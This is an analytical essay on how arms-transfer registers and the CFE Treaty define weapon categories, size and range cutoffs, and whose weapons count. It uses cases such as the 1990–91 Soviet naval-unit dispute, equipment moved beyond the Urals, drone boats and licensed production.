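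Experts discussing the old 100 mm artillery cutoff for the United Nations in 2003 pointed out that it left out 81 mm and 82 mm mortars, which fighters had used widely in recent conflicts, particularly in Africa. The present cutoff of 75 mm falls between those mortars and the next common size down, 60 mm. To get below the cutoff, a manufacturer would have to abandon the standard size and persuade customers to buy special ammunition. Tonnage and range are much easier to adjust, because a designer can take ten tonnes off a ship or 10 km off a missile's range without affecting anyone else's equipment. A drafter should therefore list the sizes already in use and, where possible, put the cutoff in a gap between them.

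In 2016 the experts also reviewed proposals to lower the artillery cutoff to 50 mm or 35 mm. Either change would have brought in 60 mm mortars, which already had a line on the form for light weapons. It would have added few other guns, because the category covers only weapons that mainly use indirect fire, and most guns between 35 mm and 57 mm are anti-aircraft weapons that fire directly at their targets. The experts noted the overlap with light weapons and the effect on the category's focus on indirect fire.

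The range cutoff causes more problems. The Grad, a Soviet-designed, truck-mounted launcher, is one of the most common rocket launchers in the world. Its standard rockets fly about 20 km, but newer ones of the same calibre can fly about 40 km, so a state that imports both kinds reports only the newer ones. Chalmers and Greene found that a cutoff of 10 km, which would cover both, had seemed achievable in 1997 before unrelated disputes blocked it.

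### A second test for small warships

A small boat can carry weapons that threaten a much larger ship. In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats of about 60 tonnes sank the Eilat, an Israeli destroyer of about 1,700 tonnes, with Soviet missiles that had a range of about 40 km. A register that used tonnage as its only test would list the destroyer but not the missile boats.

UNROCA also covers armed vessels below its 500-tonne cutoff if they can launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 km. A navy therefore can't keep a missile boat off the register just by shrinking it from 520 to 480 tonnes. It would also have to give up the boat's long-range missiles, which are probably the reason it wanted the boat.

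The 1930 naval treaty similarly exempted ships between 600 and 2,000 tons only if they had no torpedoes, no gun larger than 6.1 inches, no more than four guns larger than 3 inches, and a designed speed of no more than 20 knots. The United States built two gunboats, the Erie and the Charleston, almost exactly to these limits, with 2,000 tons, four 6-inch guns and a speed of 20 knots. The conditions were still effective, because a slow ship without torpedoes was a poor substitute for a destroyer. The treaty set no such conditions below 600 tons, and Japan built its torpedo boats in that range.

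The range cutoff in UNROCA's second test leaves another gap. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation led by South Korea concluded that a North Korean submarine had torpedoed it, probably a midget submarine of about 130 tonnes. North Korea denies this. The investigators identified a type of torpedo with a range of 10 to 15 km, so a submarine of that size armed only with such torpedoes would fall below both of UNROCA's cutoffs.

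Seven years earlier, government experts had discussed midget submarines and considered a separate cutoff of 50 tonnes for submarines, according to the United Nations report of 2003. That cutoff would have covered a 130-tonne submarine whatever torpedoes it carried. In 2016, experts reviewed a single cutoff of 150 tonnes for all vessels, which would have missed a submarine of that size unless they also lowered or removed the range requirement. Removing the range requirement was a separate proposal, and according to the 2003 report it would also bring in minelayers.

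Drone boats are an even harder case. García García and colleagues examined 60 programmes in 17 countries to develop uncrewed military vessels. None of the vessels with a known weight displaced more than 500 tonnes, and most displaced 10 tonnes or less. Most of those known to be armed weighed between one and ten tonnes and carried missiles with a range of less than 11 km. They found one clear exception, the Turkish Marlin, which has launched a missile with a range of 40 to 50 km and therefore counts as a warship. Even then, a state that reports the vessel does not have to disclose that it has no crew.

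Many of the uncrewed boats that have carried out attacks are packed with explosives and blow up when they hit the target. Some uncrewed vessels can travel more than 1,000 km, but UNROCA's second test considers only the range of the weapons a vessel launches, so an exploding boat without missiles or torpedoes does not meet it. The study recorded one attack by uncrewed vessels in 2019 and at least 22 in 2024, nearly all by surface craft.

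The register misses these boats because its drafters wrote the test for boats that launch missiles. The boats are not evidence that navies are avoiding the register. García García and colleagues explain that an uncrewed vessel's size depends on its task and payload, and that it can be much smaller than a vessel with cabins and a galley. One possible fix is to count a boat's own range when it is designed to explode on impact. UNROCA's missile category already treats flying drones similarly if they have the characteristics of missiles.

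The tonnage cutoff would have to fall from 500 tonnes to about one tonne to cover drone boats, and the register would then fill up with small crewed boats. The study suggests that a separate subcategory for armed uncrewed vessels, with its own technical description, would be more practical.

### The case for cutoffs

The main argument against dropping cutoffs altogether is the work it would create. García García and colleagues expect that governments would reject even a much lower tonnage cutoff for warships, because it would add to the reporting burden and bring in coastal patrol boats that they do not consider a threat to international security. The British audit supports this view, since the inshore patrol boats added many vessels but almost no tonnage.

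Cutoffs also keep the form simple for states with little to declare. A country that imports only mortars and patrol boats below the cutoffs can file a nil return on the seven main categories. If the cutoffs were lowered, it would have to collect figures from its army, navy and customs service every year. The experts of 2016 warned in their report to the United Nations that a new category for small arms would leave fewer states able to file nil returns. Many governments already struggle with the number of reports they must file, and UNODA now lets Arms Trade Treaty members reuse their treaty report for UNROCA to reduce "reporting fatigue".

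High cutoffs can also discourage participation, because a government worried about mortars has little reason to report on destroyers. The report of a 2002 workshop for West African states, which the United Nations summarized in 2003, noted that lower cutoffs for artillery and warships could make the register more relevant to the region. Only 32 percent of African states had reported for 2001, the highest share up to then.

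There is not enough evidence to say which effect is stronger. The artillery cutoff fell to 75 mm in 2003 and overall participation declined from 2008 onwards, but too many other things changed in those years to tell how the cutoff affected participation.

The extra work a lower cutoff creates also depends on the weapon. A navy keeps a list of its ships and buys only a few each year, so adding boats of 100 tonnes might take an official an afternoon. Mortars and short-range rockets are cheaper and far more numerous, and several agencies may buy them under separate contracts. A register can therefore set a lower cutoff for ships, relative to their size, than for mortars or rockets.

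## Defining weapons by role or by physical features

A drafter can define a category by an item's physical features or by its role. A feature test relies on properties that someone can measure or count, such as weight, gun calibre or number of seats. A role test is based on the item's purpose, as in UNROCA's combat aircraft category, which covers aircraft "designed, equipped or modified" to attack targets, whatever their size or speed.

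The weakness of feature tests is that a small change can take an item out of the count, as the cruisers and export missiles built just under a cutoff show. Making an aircraft 5 percent lighter would not take it out of a role-based category. However, the state that files the return decides what the aircraft is for, and it may in good faith reach a different answer from its trading partner.

Suppose a manufacturer builds a training aircraft with attachment points for bombs under its wings, and a foreign air force orders it without bomb racks or a sight. One official could conclude that the manufacturer designed it for attack, and another that it is a trainer because it lacks the equipment to attack. If the air force adds the racks and sight a year later, the aircraft clearly meets the definition, but the transfer has already taken place.

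### The grey area for trainers and helicopters

Laurance and colleagues found that in UNROCA's first year, neither the exporter nor the importer reported several deliveries of trainer aircraft that public sources described as meeting the definition: Swiss PC-9s to Thailand, Brazilian Tucanos to Colombia, and Czechoslovak L-59 jets to Egypt. The United States and the Philippines also left out Model 530MG and 500D helicopters, which SIPRI's sources identified as armed versions.

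Laurance and colleagues call this a "grey area" that arose because governments could decide whether an aircraft fitted the category. They saw no sign of cheating but suspected that the heading "attack helicopters" had misled some officials, since most people use the term for heavily armed helicopters and not for light ones with a machine gun or naval ones that hunt submarines. A heading such as "armed helicopters" might have prevented some omissions. The definition also requires an integrated system for aiming the weapons, and officials could disagree about whether a simple gunsight is enough.

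The missing aircraft posed little threat to neighbouring countries, but Iraq, Guatemala and Myanmar had used armed Swiss PC-7s and PC-9s extensively in counter-insurgency. The gap therefore matters more to readers worried about civil wars than to those watching for an invasion.

The number of weapons left out because of category definitions is hard to establish. SIPRI recorded 447 combat aircraft delivered in 1992, and governments declared 270. Some of the difference comes from states that filed no return, and some from SIPRI's errors. For example, SIPRI recorded 36 second-hand Skyhawks as delivered to Argentina in 1992, but they probably arrived in 1993.

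Another way to judge the wording is to check how often only one state listed the items in a transfer when both states had filed returns. The table uses the counts Laurance and colleagues published for 1992.

| Category | Main test | Items declared | Declared by only one of two reporting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Weight and gun calibre | 1,733 | 63 (4%) |
| Artillery | Calibre | 1,676 | 147 (9%) |
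| Combat aircraft | Role | 270 | 35 (13%) |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Squad size or weapon | 1,625 | 247 (15%) |
| Attack helicopters | Role and aiming system | 40 | 23 (58%) |
| Warships | Tonnage or weapon range | 33 | 25 (76%) |

The helicopter figure fits the idea that role tests cause disagreement, although 40 is a small number. Warships did worst even though they had a feature test. Germany declared a submarine that it had not yet handed over to South Korea, Malta declared seven patrol boats that probably did not qualify, and Greece declared seven frigates that it had only leased from the United States. A tonnage test can determine whether a ship is large enough to count, but not whether a lease is a transfer or when a delivery takes place.

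The table also understates the problem with combat aircraft, because it leaves out transfers that neither side declared. For example, it omits the Czechoslovak jets for Egypt, which neither government declared in its return.

### Lists of named types in the CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty left less to each state's judgement. Its negotiators spent months on definitions, and *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Houser, 1990) records that NATO proposed dividing tanks and armoured combat vehicles into subcategories with their own limits. The final treaty did this for armoured combat vehicles. A troop carrier with a cannon of 20 mm or more counted as an infantry fighting vehicle, and one with a smaller weapon counted as a personnel carrier. A third group, heavy armament combat vehicles, had guns of at least 75 mm but fell outside the other definitions. Each alliance could have up to 30,000 armoured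 combat vehicles, of which no more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament combat vehicles.

The treaty supplemented these definitions with a protocol that listed existing models by name. The BTR-80 was listed as a personnel carrier, so an official who had to report one did not need to classify it. States also supplied technical data and photographs of each type, which inspectors could compare with the vehicles they found. New models had to meet the general definitions, and the parties could add them to the list without amending the treaty. A consultative group of all the parties dealt with ambiguous cases by consensus.

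An army might use the same hull for a troop carrier, a command post, a radio vehicle or an artillery tractor, and an outside observer could not easily tell them apart. The treaty called a vehicle a "look-alike" if it shared a troop carrier's chassis and general appearance, had no gun of 20 mm or more, and had been built or altered so that it could not carry an infantry squad. Look-alikes did not count toward the limits, but states had to declare how many they had and where they were.

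The MT-LB, a lightly armoured Soviet tracked vehicle, shows how this worked. Soviet units used it to tow guns and carry their crews and ammunition, but its benches could also seat infantry. The treaty listed it as a personnel carrier. To exclude one from the count, a state had to remove the seats on the left-hand side and weld ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The vehicle then became an MT-LB-AT, which the treaty listed as a look-alike. An inspector could look inside for the racks and welds instead of having to decide whether the crew were artillerymen or infantry.

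This procedure turned a vehicle's role into a physical feature, but a workshop could cut the welds and put the seats back, so the treaty also depended on repeated inspection. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, which reproduces a US Senate report on the treaty, each country eventually had to accept a yearly number of inspections equal to 15 percent of its declared units and facilities. If inspectors had chosen at random and visited one unit per inspection, any given unit would have had a 56 percent chance of at least one visit in five years. An army secretly converting hundreds of vehicles back would have run a much higher risk of detection, because it would have had to hide the work at many units.

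The treaty handled some trainers in the same way. Two-seat versions of Soviet fighters, such as the MiG-21U and MiG-23U, counted as combat aircraft unless their owner disarmed them and had them certified as unarmed. The owner could not refuse other parties' inspections of this process. Under UNROCA, by contrast, a government can decide on its own that a trainer does not count.

UNROCA could adopt the CFE Treaty's lists of models more easily than its inspections. The treaty covered a limited number of models in one region, and its parties had already agreed to inspections. A worldwide list would be longer, and somebody would have to maintain it. If only listed models counted, a manufacturer could avoid the list by changing a design slightly and selling it under a new name. A list is safer when it settles known cases and the general definition still covers everything else. Even a short list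 of armed trainers and light helicopters would have answered most of the questions that arose in 1992.

### Why air-defence missiles are missing

UNROCA's categories were chosen to concentrate on offensive weapons. Hendrik Wagenmakers, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the 1992 expert panel, described them as "weapons indispensable for surprise attacks and large-scale military actions" that were also fairly easy to identify and monitor. The panel could not agree on what "offensive" meant in practice, but it still excluded ground-to-air missiles. Laurance and colleagues report that it did so because of their "non-offensive" character, although the panel never formally gave that reason.

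There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. An air-defence battery that protects a city cannot occupy a neighbour's territory, and it makes a surprise air attack less likely to succeed. If declaring the battery caused as much alarm as declaring bombers, a register could discourage purchases that make war less likely. An attacker could also use the published number of missiles to plan how many it would have to destroy or make the defender use up.

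But air defence can make an offensive possible. In October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal protected by surface-to-air missiles, which kept much of the Israeli air force away. When Egyptian tanks moved beyond the missiles' range on 14 October, they suffered heavy losses, partly from air attack. A neighbour that knew only about Egypt's tanks and aircraft would have missed one of the main reasons the crossing succeeded.

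Some air-defence missiles can also hit targets on the ground. Russia has fired S-300 missiles at Ukrainian cities since 2022, and although they are inaccurate against ground targets, they can still kill many people. Iraq used engines from Soviet surface-to-air missiles to power its Al Samoud 2 ballistic missile. A definition based on a weapon's role at the time of sale cannot account for a use that the buyer adopts years later.

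The register's coverage is not consistent with the reasoning behind it, since it includes ship-launched and portable air-defence missiles. The United Nations describes the portable missiles as an exceptional addition. That addition had little to do with offensive military operations, because governments were worried in 2003 that terrorists would use the missiles against airliners.

### Aircraft and vehicles that support an attack

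The combat aircraft category includes an electronic warfare aircraft if its manufacturer adapted it from a fighter, as Boeing did with the EA-18G Growler, but not if the manufacturer adapted it from an airliner or transport. The category can therefore include one aircraft and leave out another that does the same job.

The experts who reviewed UNROCA in 2016 considered several proposals to close gaps of this kind.

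| Category | Proposed additions in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Armoured combat vehicles | Vehicles for reconnaissance, command or electronic warfare; recovery vehicles, tank transporters, amphibious vehicles and bridge-layers |
| Combat aircraft | Aircraft for reconnaissance, command, electronic warfare, refuelling or airdrops |
| Attack helicopters | Helicopters for reconnaissance, target acquisition, communications, command, electronic warfare, mine-laying or carrying troops |
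| Missiles and launchers | Ground-to-air missiles and their launchers |

They adopted none of these and left them for the next group to review. The definitions in UNODA's 2023 guide still omitted all the equipment in the table, except vehicles and aircraft that already qualified for another reason.

The 2016 report describes two views of the register's purpose that explain much of the disagreement. Some experts saw the seven categories as a set of weapons essential to offensive operations and did not want to dilute it. Others argued that the register exists to reveal excessive and destabilizing accumulations of arms, so an individual weapon's character should not decide whether it is included. On the second view, refuelling aircraft could be included.

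A register can focus on offensive weapons and still cover support equipment. The CFE negotiators had the same focus, but they recognized that an army needs bridges to cross rivers quickly. NATO proposed limits on bridging equipment in 1989, and the final treaty allowed each alliance only 740 armoured bridge-layers in active units. The treaty defined them by a physical feature, a built-in mechanism for laying and picking up a bridge.

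Several of the 2016 proposals would have been harder to apply. A helicopter for "command and control of troops" may differ from an ordinary one only in its radios, and almost any military helicopter can carry troops. Refuelling aircraft are much easier to identify, because they have pumps and hoses or a boom that other aircraft lack. The experts could have separated the proposals that had a clear physical test from the rest.

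Governments also worry that a wider definition could have effects outside the register. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, in October 2025 that some countries had used the register for purposes outside its scope, such as setting the terms of arms embargoes. The delegate was therefore sceptical of expanding it. The 2016 experts were told that the Security Council had used the definitions for embargoes in only two cases.

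The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms exports, also borrowed UNROCA's seven categories. Its members' national definitions must cover at least what UNROCA covered when the treaty entered into force in 2014, so later changes to the register do not automatically add to their obligations. This makes an expert panel less likely to create new legal duties by accident, but it leaves the treaty with older wording. Control Arms' *ATT Scope* (2026), a statement by a coalition of campaign groups, notes that some critics already considered the list too limited and out of date when states adopted the treaty.

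### Drones and definitions that age

The original combat aircraft definition did not mention pilots, so a government could reasonably have read it as covering armed drones, though another could have taken "aircraft" to mean something with a crew. The United States first fired missiles from a Predator drone in combat in 2001, but UNROCA did not name armed drones until the 2016 review.

The new wording settled the main question but may have narrowed the category. Before the change, a state could have argued that a reconnaissance version of an armed drone counted, but the text now mentions reconnaissance versions only for crewed aircraft.

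The same experts put off a decision on armed drone helicopters because they had little evidence that states were trading them. They encouraged governments to identify any such transfers in the comments column. A later review added these drones, and UNODA now names them in the heading of category V. After 2016 the trade grew far faster than a review every three years could follow, as Britain's deliveries to Ukraine show, although waiting for evidence had seemed sensible at the time.

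One-way attack drones are the hardest to categorize. UNODA describes them as systems that are themselves the weapon and circle in the air until they strike, but it does not say which category they belong to, and the definitions allow more than one.

| Drone | Combat drone (category IV) | Rotary-wing combat drone (category V) | Missile (category VII) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136: fixed wing, range over 1,000 km | Arguable, since it contains a warhead but does not release a weapon | No | Yes, if the state accepts that it has the characteristics of a missile |
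| Switchblade 300: fixed wing, range about 10 km in its original version | Arguable, for the same reason | No | No, because its range is under 25 km |
| Quadcopter with an explosive charge and a video link, range under 25 km | No | Only if the camera and controls count as an integrated aiming system | No |

An exporter could list 500 Shahed-type drones as missiles while the importer lists them as combat drones. Both would be reporting honestly, but anyone who compared their returns would find an apparent discrepancy of 500 in each category. A neighbour who saw only the importer's return might think the importer had acquired 500 reusable aircraft rather than 500 single-use weapons.

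The distinction is also becoming less useful. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* finds that better guidance, engines and warheads are making one-way drones more like short-range missiles. It adds that existing agreements, including the Missile Technology Control Regime, cover only some of the weapons now in use. However, the regime avoids arguments over whether a weapon is a drone or a missile, because it applies the same range and payload figures to both.

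An official declaring one-way drones should check the 2025 expert report (A/80/121) before choosing a line, and should name the model in the remarks column whichever line they choose. A drafter starting afresh could give these drones their own line, divided into range bands, so that a 10 km drone and a 1,000 km drone are not counted in the same total.

### Matching the test to the item

Feature tests work best when a weapon needs the measured feature to fill its role, and role tests work best when very different designs can fill the same role. Many items need a mix of both tests.

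| Item | Suitable test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks, artillery and large warships | Weight, calibre or tonnage | Officials can look these up, and large changes would reduce the weapon's usefulness |
| Armoured vehicles with several uses | Seats and weapons, with a separate line for look-alikes | The outside of the vehicle does not reveal its use |
| Trainers and light helicopters | Role, plus a list of known armed types and visible signs such as weapon attachment points | Small changes can turn an unarmed aircraft into an armed one |
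| Refuelling aircraft and bridge-layers | The equipment fitted for the task | The equipment is visible and has few other uses |
| One-way attack drones | A built-in warhead, with range bands | The same test works for different shapes and engines |
| Designs that do not exist yet | Role | Nobody can know which features to measure |

How a definition combines its tests matters as much as which tests it uses. As with small warships, an item is harder to leave off the form if it counts when it meets either of two tests. A safer definition of an armed drone would cover any drone that has a built-in warhead or fittings for weapons, or that its owner's forces use to attack targets. Officials can check for fittings, and the test of use covers improvised designs.

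Even this definition would miss a commercial quadcopter when it is sold. UNODA notes that some armed drones are off-the-shelf models to which users later attach explosives. Before then, a quadcopter sold to a combat unit may be identical to one sold to a wedding photographer, and the exporter can tell the two sales apart only by the buyer's name.

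## Deciding whose weapons count

Some rules make a declaration depend on who owns the weapon. If a government moves a tank from its army to its navy, the tank keeps the same gun and armour but may no longer count. This is reclassification, which means moving an item to an excluded type, owner or place without changing what it can do. It is usually much cheaper than designing a weapon to stay below a cutoff, because it may take only an order and some rail transport. The best-documented case almost stopped the CFE Treaty from taking effect.

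### The equipment missing from the Soviet data

On 18 November 1990, the day before the 22 states signed the treaty, their delegates exchanged books of data in Vienna. The Soviet Union left out more than 6,000 items inside the treaty area, which ran from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. The items belonged to naval infantry, coastal defence units, the Strategic Rocket Forces (which operated land-based nuclear missiles), civil defence, internal security bodies, and DOSAAF, a society that gave civilians military training.

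States had 90 days to correct their data. The Soviet Union accepted that DOSAAF's equipment counted, along with the tanks and artillery of internal security bodies. But it still left out almost 5,500 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, which reproduces a US legal commentary on the later settlement.

| Holder | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
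|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |

Much of this equipment came from the army. According to a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Soviet high command had reassigned three motor rifle divisions to naval forces and created the coastal defence forces as a new kind of naval unit. During the negotiations, delegates had assumed that all of the equipment would count.

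### The argument over Article III

The mandate for the negotiations had excluded naval forces. The Soviet Union argued that the treaty therefore did not cover tanks and guns belonging to naval units, even units on land. It classed the rocket forces' vehicles as internal security equipment, which the treaty exempted. It never explained why it had left out the 18 civil defence vehicles.

The other 21 signatories replied that naval infantry and coastal defence equipment counted under Article III. The article covered every item of the five types in the treaty area, apart from a short list of exceptions such as museum pieces, equipment awaiting export and armoured vehicles held by internal security bodies. The list did not mention naval infantry or coastal defence.

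The other states had the stronger case. The signatories had made a separate declaration on land-based naval aircraft, which suggests that naval equipment needed an explicit exemption. *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Wilcox 2020), a dissertation that draws on Soviet archives, reports that the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, came close to conceding this. He told the chief US negotiator that he would have sought a similar written exemption for the navy's land equipment if he had negotiated the treaty himself. The negotiators had also agreed that inspectors could visit naval infantry only through challenge inspections, which a host can sometimes refuse. They would have had no reason to do so if the treaty did not apply to naval infantry.

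On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted corrected data that still left out the disputed equipment. The same day, US Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. Baker later told the Soviet foreign minister that 22 countries had signed the treaty and "only one has changed the rules". Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July, almost eight months after the signing.

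### The settlement of June 1991

Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, brought new proposals to Washington in May. The signatories met in Vienna on 14 June to accept the result. The Soviet Union made a legally binding statement, and the other 21 states agreed to it.

The naval units kept their equipment but could not exceed the numbers they had held when the treaty was signed. To offset that equipment, the Soviet Union had to remove an extra 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces from the treaty area. Its overall limit of 13,150 tanks now included the navy's. It also had to provide detailed data on the naval units and accept challenge inspections of them.

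The rocket forces' vehicles stayed exempt from the limits, but they could number no more than 1,701, and all had to be personnel carriers. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the United States accepted the exemption more readily because it worried about the security of Soviet nuclear material if the Soviet Union became unstable.

Under Section VI of the Soviet statement, all land-based equipment in the treaty's categories counts "irrespective of assignment" unless the treaty or a related document specifically exempts it. This is the most useful sentence for a drafter because it covered the civil defence vehicles without a separate argument about civil defence, and it prevented the Soviet Union from later excluding equipment by assigning it to a new body.

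Neither side had to give up its reading of Article III. The statement referred to equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", which avoided the question of whether the treaty limited the navy's tanks. A British minister assured Parliament that the Soviet Union would "in practice" comply with the limits (Hansard, 1991).

The compensation was weaker than it looks from the totals. Of the 1,725 armoured vehicles, 753 were MT-LBs that the Soviet Union could turn into uncounted look-alikes. It had to destroy or convert only half of the other items, including the tanks, inside the treaty area. It could move the remaining 1,492 east and destroy the same number of different items there, which let it keep newer equipment and scrap older equipment.

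### Equipment moved beyond the Urals

The Soviet Union had also moved a much larger amount of equipment out of the treaty area before it signed. Its tanks west of the Urals fell from 41,580 in July 1988 to 20,694 in November 1990. It had destroyed, exported or converted some of the missing tanks, but had sent many others to units and depots in Asia. In total, it moved more than 50,000 tanks, artillery pieces and other items east, according to the Federation of American Scientists history.

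This was legal, because no state had signed the treaty yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, a report for the US Congress, also says the move was not a violation, but that it reduced the amount the Soviet Union would have to destroy. The move was not a secret either, since the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had sent Baker figures on 13 October 1990, five weeks before the signing. American officials still told Bush at first that the Soviet data were 20,000 to 40,000 items short. By January 1991, US intelligence had cut the estimate to between 2,000 and 3,000.

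On 14 June 1991 the Soviet Union made a separate political pledge to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by the end of 1995. That was less than a third of what it had moved there. Other states had no right to inspect the work, although the Soviet Union promised to provide enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm it.

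Russia inherited the pledge but missed the deadline. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general told the other parties that the work was too expensive and that bad weather and poor maintenance had already made the equipment useless. In May 1996 the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia agreed to leave hatches and engine covers open on weather-damaged vehicles and to invite foreign experts to see them before disposal.

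A drafter can make this kind of move easier to see by having the first declaration cover an early date. If the CFE parties had also exchanged verified data for the day negotiations opened in March 1989, and had reported what happened to each item that later left the area, the move would have been on record from the start. It would still have been legal, but other governments would have had less reason to suspect that tens of thousands of items were missing.

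### Reform or evasion

Soviet officials said both changes had ordinary military reasons. A senior general dated the transfer of the three divisions to 1987, two years before the CFE negotiations began, and said the aim was to protect Soviet sea lanes against the stronger navies of the United States and NATO. Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev, an adviser to President Gorbachev, said that forces were leaving Eastern Europe so quickly that the western Soviet Union did not have enough bases for their equipment.

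Other evidence suggests that the military wanted to avoid the treaty's limits. Wilcox quotes a December 1990 report to Gorbachev that called a reserve of equipment beyond the Urals "extremely necessary" because NATO would otherwise have a 1.4-to-1 advantage. Within two months, nearly all the same officials approved instructions for the new foreign minister to assure Baker that the Soviet Union did not intend to create such a reserve.

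Yazov gave his reasons on the naval units in a memo to Gorbachev in March 1991. He warned that accepting the American position would add 3,439 items to the 19,700 that the Soviet Union already had to destroy. He also warned that it could lead to limits on Soviet naval aircraft and make the United States less likely to negotiate over its own navy. Shevardnadze apparently first heard the argument about naval units from a Soviet general at a meeting with Baker in December 1990, and he resigned later that month.

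Both explanations could be true. The army may have had good reasons to move equipment and then noticed that the new owner or location could keep it out of the treaty. The evidence of a deliberate reserve is strong for the equipment beyond the Urals, because the officials described the plan in writing. It is weaker for the naval divisions, because Yazov's memo gives his reasons for defending their exemption in 1991 but not the high command's reasons for moving them. A rule that counts equipment regardless of assignment avoids the question of motive, because the total is the same either way.

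### Weapons that a state builds itself

UNROCA requests data on imports but only invites data on national production, so it treats a weapon differently depending on where it was made. Suppose two rival states each add 100 tanks in a year, one by importing them and the other by building them. If both comply fully with the request, the first declares 100 tanks and the second declares none.

When a state imports weapons, the exporter's return should also record the purchase, but no other country reports what a state buys from its own manufacturers. The register therefore shows least about the countries with the largest arms industries, unless they volunteer the information.

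According to the United Nations, government experts discussed in 2016 whether this made UNROCA "inherently discriminatory" and whether it discouraged states from taking part. They examined a proposal to request production data on the same basis as imports, but did not recommend it. An average of 10 states a year had reported production data in 2012–2015, down from 21 in 2008–2011. A delegate told a United Nations committee in 2022 that the experts who met that year had supplied model forms for reporting production and holdings.

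Licensed production is the hardest case, because a foreign company provides the design and often many of the parts, while the buyer's own industry completes the weapon. Laurance and colleagues found that licensed production accounted for 42 percent of the armoured combat vehicles in SIPRI's data for 1992 that met UNROCA's definition. Neither the supplier's government nor the buyer's had to report these vehicles, because UNROCA treats licensed production as national production.

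India was building a German-designed submarine at a shipyard in Mumbai. UNROCA's rules treated the submarine as entirely domestic, so neither India nor Germany had to declare it. Germany declared a "submarine kit" anyway. SIPRI counted 90 percent of the submarine's value as trade between the two countries.

The line between a kit and licensed production is also unclear. A complete weapon in kit form counts as a transfer, but Laurance and colleagues note that some licensed work is little more than unpacking, bolting and painting. Belgium and Italy both declared a transfer of 10 A-109 helicopters, although SIPRI's sources indicated that a Belgian company assembled them with some local parts, in which case declaring them would have been optional.

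In August 2025 Poland ordered 180 K2 tanks from South Korea. A Polish factory is due to build 61 of them. If the two governments treat those 61 as licensed production, they could leave a third of the order off the register without breaking any rule.

It is simpler to count every weapon when a state's forces receive it, and record its origin in a separate column, than to define imports with a cutoff. If, for example, a weapon counted as an import when more than half its value came from abroad, companies could shift work between factories to get below 50 percent, and few governments would want to publish the prices needed to check them. With a separate column for origin, a disagreement over whether the Belgian helicopters were kits would affect that column but not the total. The total should include only deliveries to the state's own forces, since weapons built for export will already appear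 as transfers.

### Coast guards and internal security forces

China has the world's largest coast guard, with about 160 ships of 1,000 tons or more by the Japanese government's count. Around 2021 the Chinese navy gave it 22 Type 056 corvettes, warships of roughly 1,500 tonnes each. The ships lost their missiles but kept their 76 mm guns. A declaration limited to the navy would show 22 fewer ships, totaling about 33,000 tonnes, although the government still had all of them. Removing the missiles made the ships less dangerous, so the transfer was more than a reclassification, but China could put them back.

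UNROCA does not specifically exclude coast guards. Laurance and colleagues point out that it organizes transfers by country, not by the service that receives the weapon. A patrol ship of more than 500 tonnes that a coast guard buys abroad should therefore count if it is "armed and equipped for military use", though governments can easily disagree about what that phrase means. The optional form for holdings covers only "military" holdings.

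Because coast guards have different legal status in different countries, a count of military ships could include American coast guard ships and leave out Japanese ones. The US Coast Guard is legally part of the armed forces, and its largest patrol ships displace about 4,500 tonnes and carry a 57 mm gun. Japan's coast guard has larger ships, some with 40 mm guns, but Japanese law bars it from being organized or trained as a military force.

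Internal security forces create a similar gap on land. Russia's National Guard, which President Putin set up in 2016, has more than 300,000 personnel by most estimates. Lawmakers allowed it to have heavy weapons in 2023, after the Wagner Group, a private military company, staged a mutiny. The defence ministry said Wagner then handed it more than 2,000 pieces of equipment, including tanks and rocket launchers. A declaration that covered only the armed forces could have missed both the National Guard's equipment and Wagner's.

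The CFE Treaty tried to stop states from evading its limits by moving equipment to internal security forces. It exempted these forces' armoured vehicles, but a state that gave them more than 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles had to count the excess toward its limits. States also had to notify the other parties when they reassigned equipment from their armed forces to internal security forces, but the treaty set no general limit on how many personnel carriers these forces could have.

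Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, alleged in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* (1995) that Russia had exploited the exemption. He wrote that an American general had suggested moving the disputed naval divisions to the Interior Ministry, and that the ministry's troops had grown to about 800,000 people with thousands of exempt tanks, guns and other vehicles. Parts of this are doubtful, because the 1991 settlement left the disputed equipment with the naval units, and the Soviet Union had already accepted that tanks and artillery held by internal security bodies counted. The allegation is more plausible for personnel carriers, which the treaty did exempt without a general limit.

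### Counting by type and control

These cases suggest that drafters should count items by what they are and who controls them, and allow exemptions only for named purposes and a stated number of items. A clause could require each state to declare every item in the listed categories that any part of its government controls, or that a private group operates on its behalf, wherever the item is and whoever made it.

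| Case | Why the item could drop out | What the rule would require |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet naval units | The navy owned the tanks | Count them with the army's tanks |
| Equipment east of the Urals | It was outside the treaty area | Declare it, with its location in a separate column |
| Submarine built in India | India built it under licence | Count it when the Indian navy receives it |
| Chinese corvettes | The coast guard received them | Count them, and name the service |
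| Soviet rocket forces | The vehicles guarded nuclear missiles | Exempt up to 1,701 personnel carriers |

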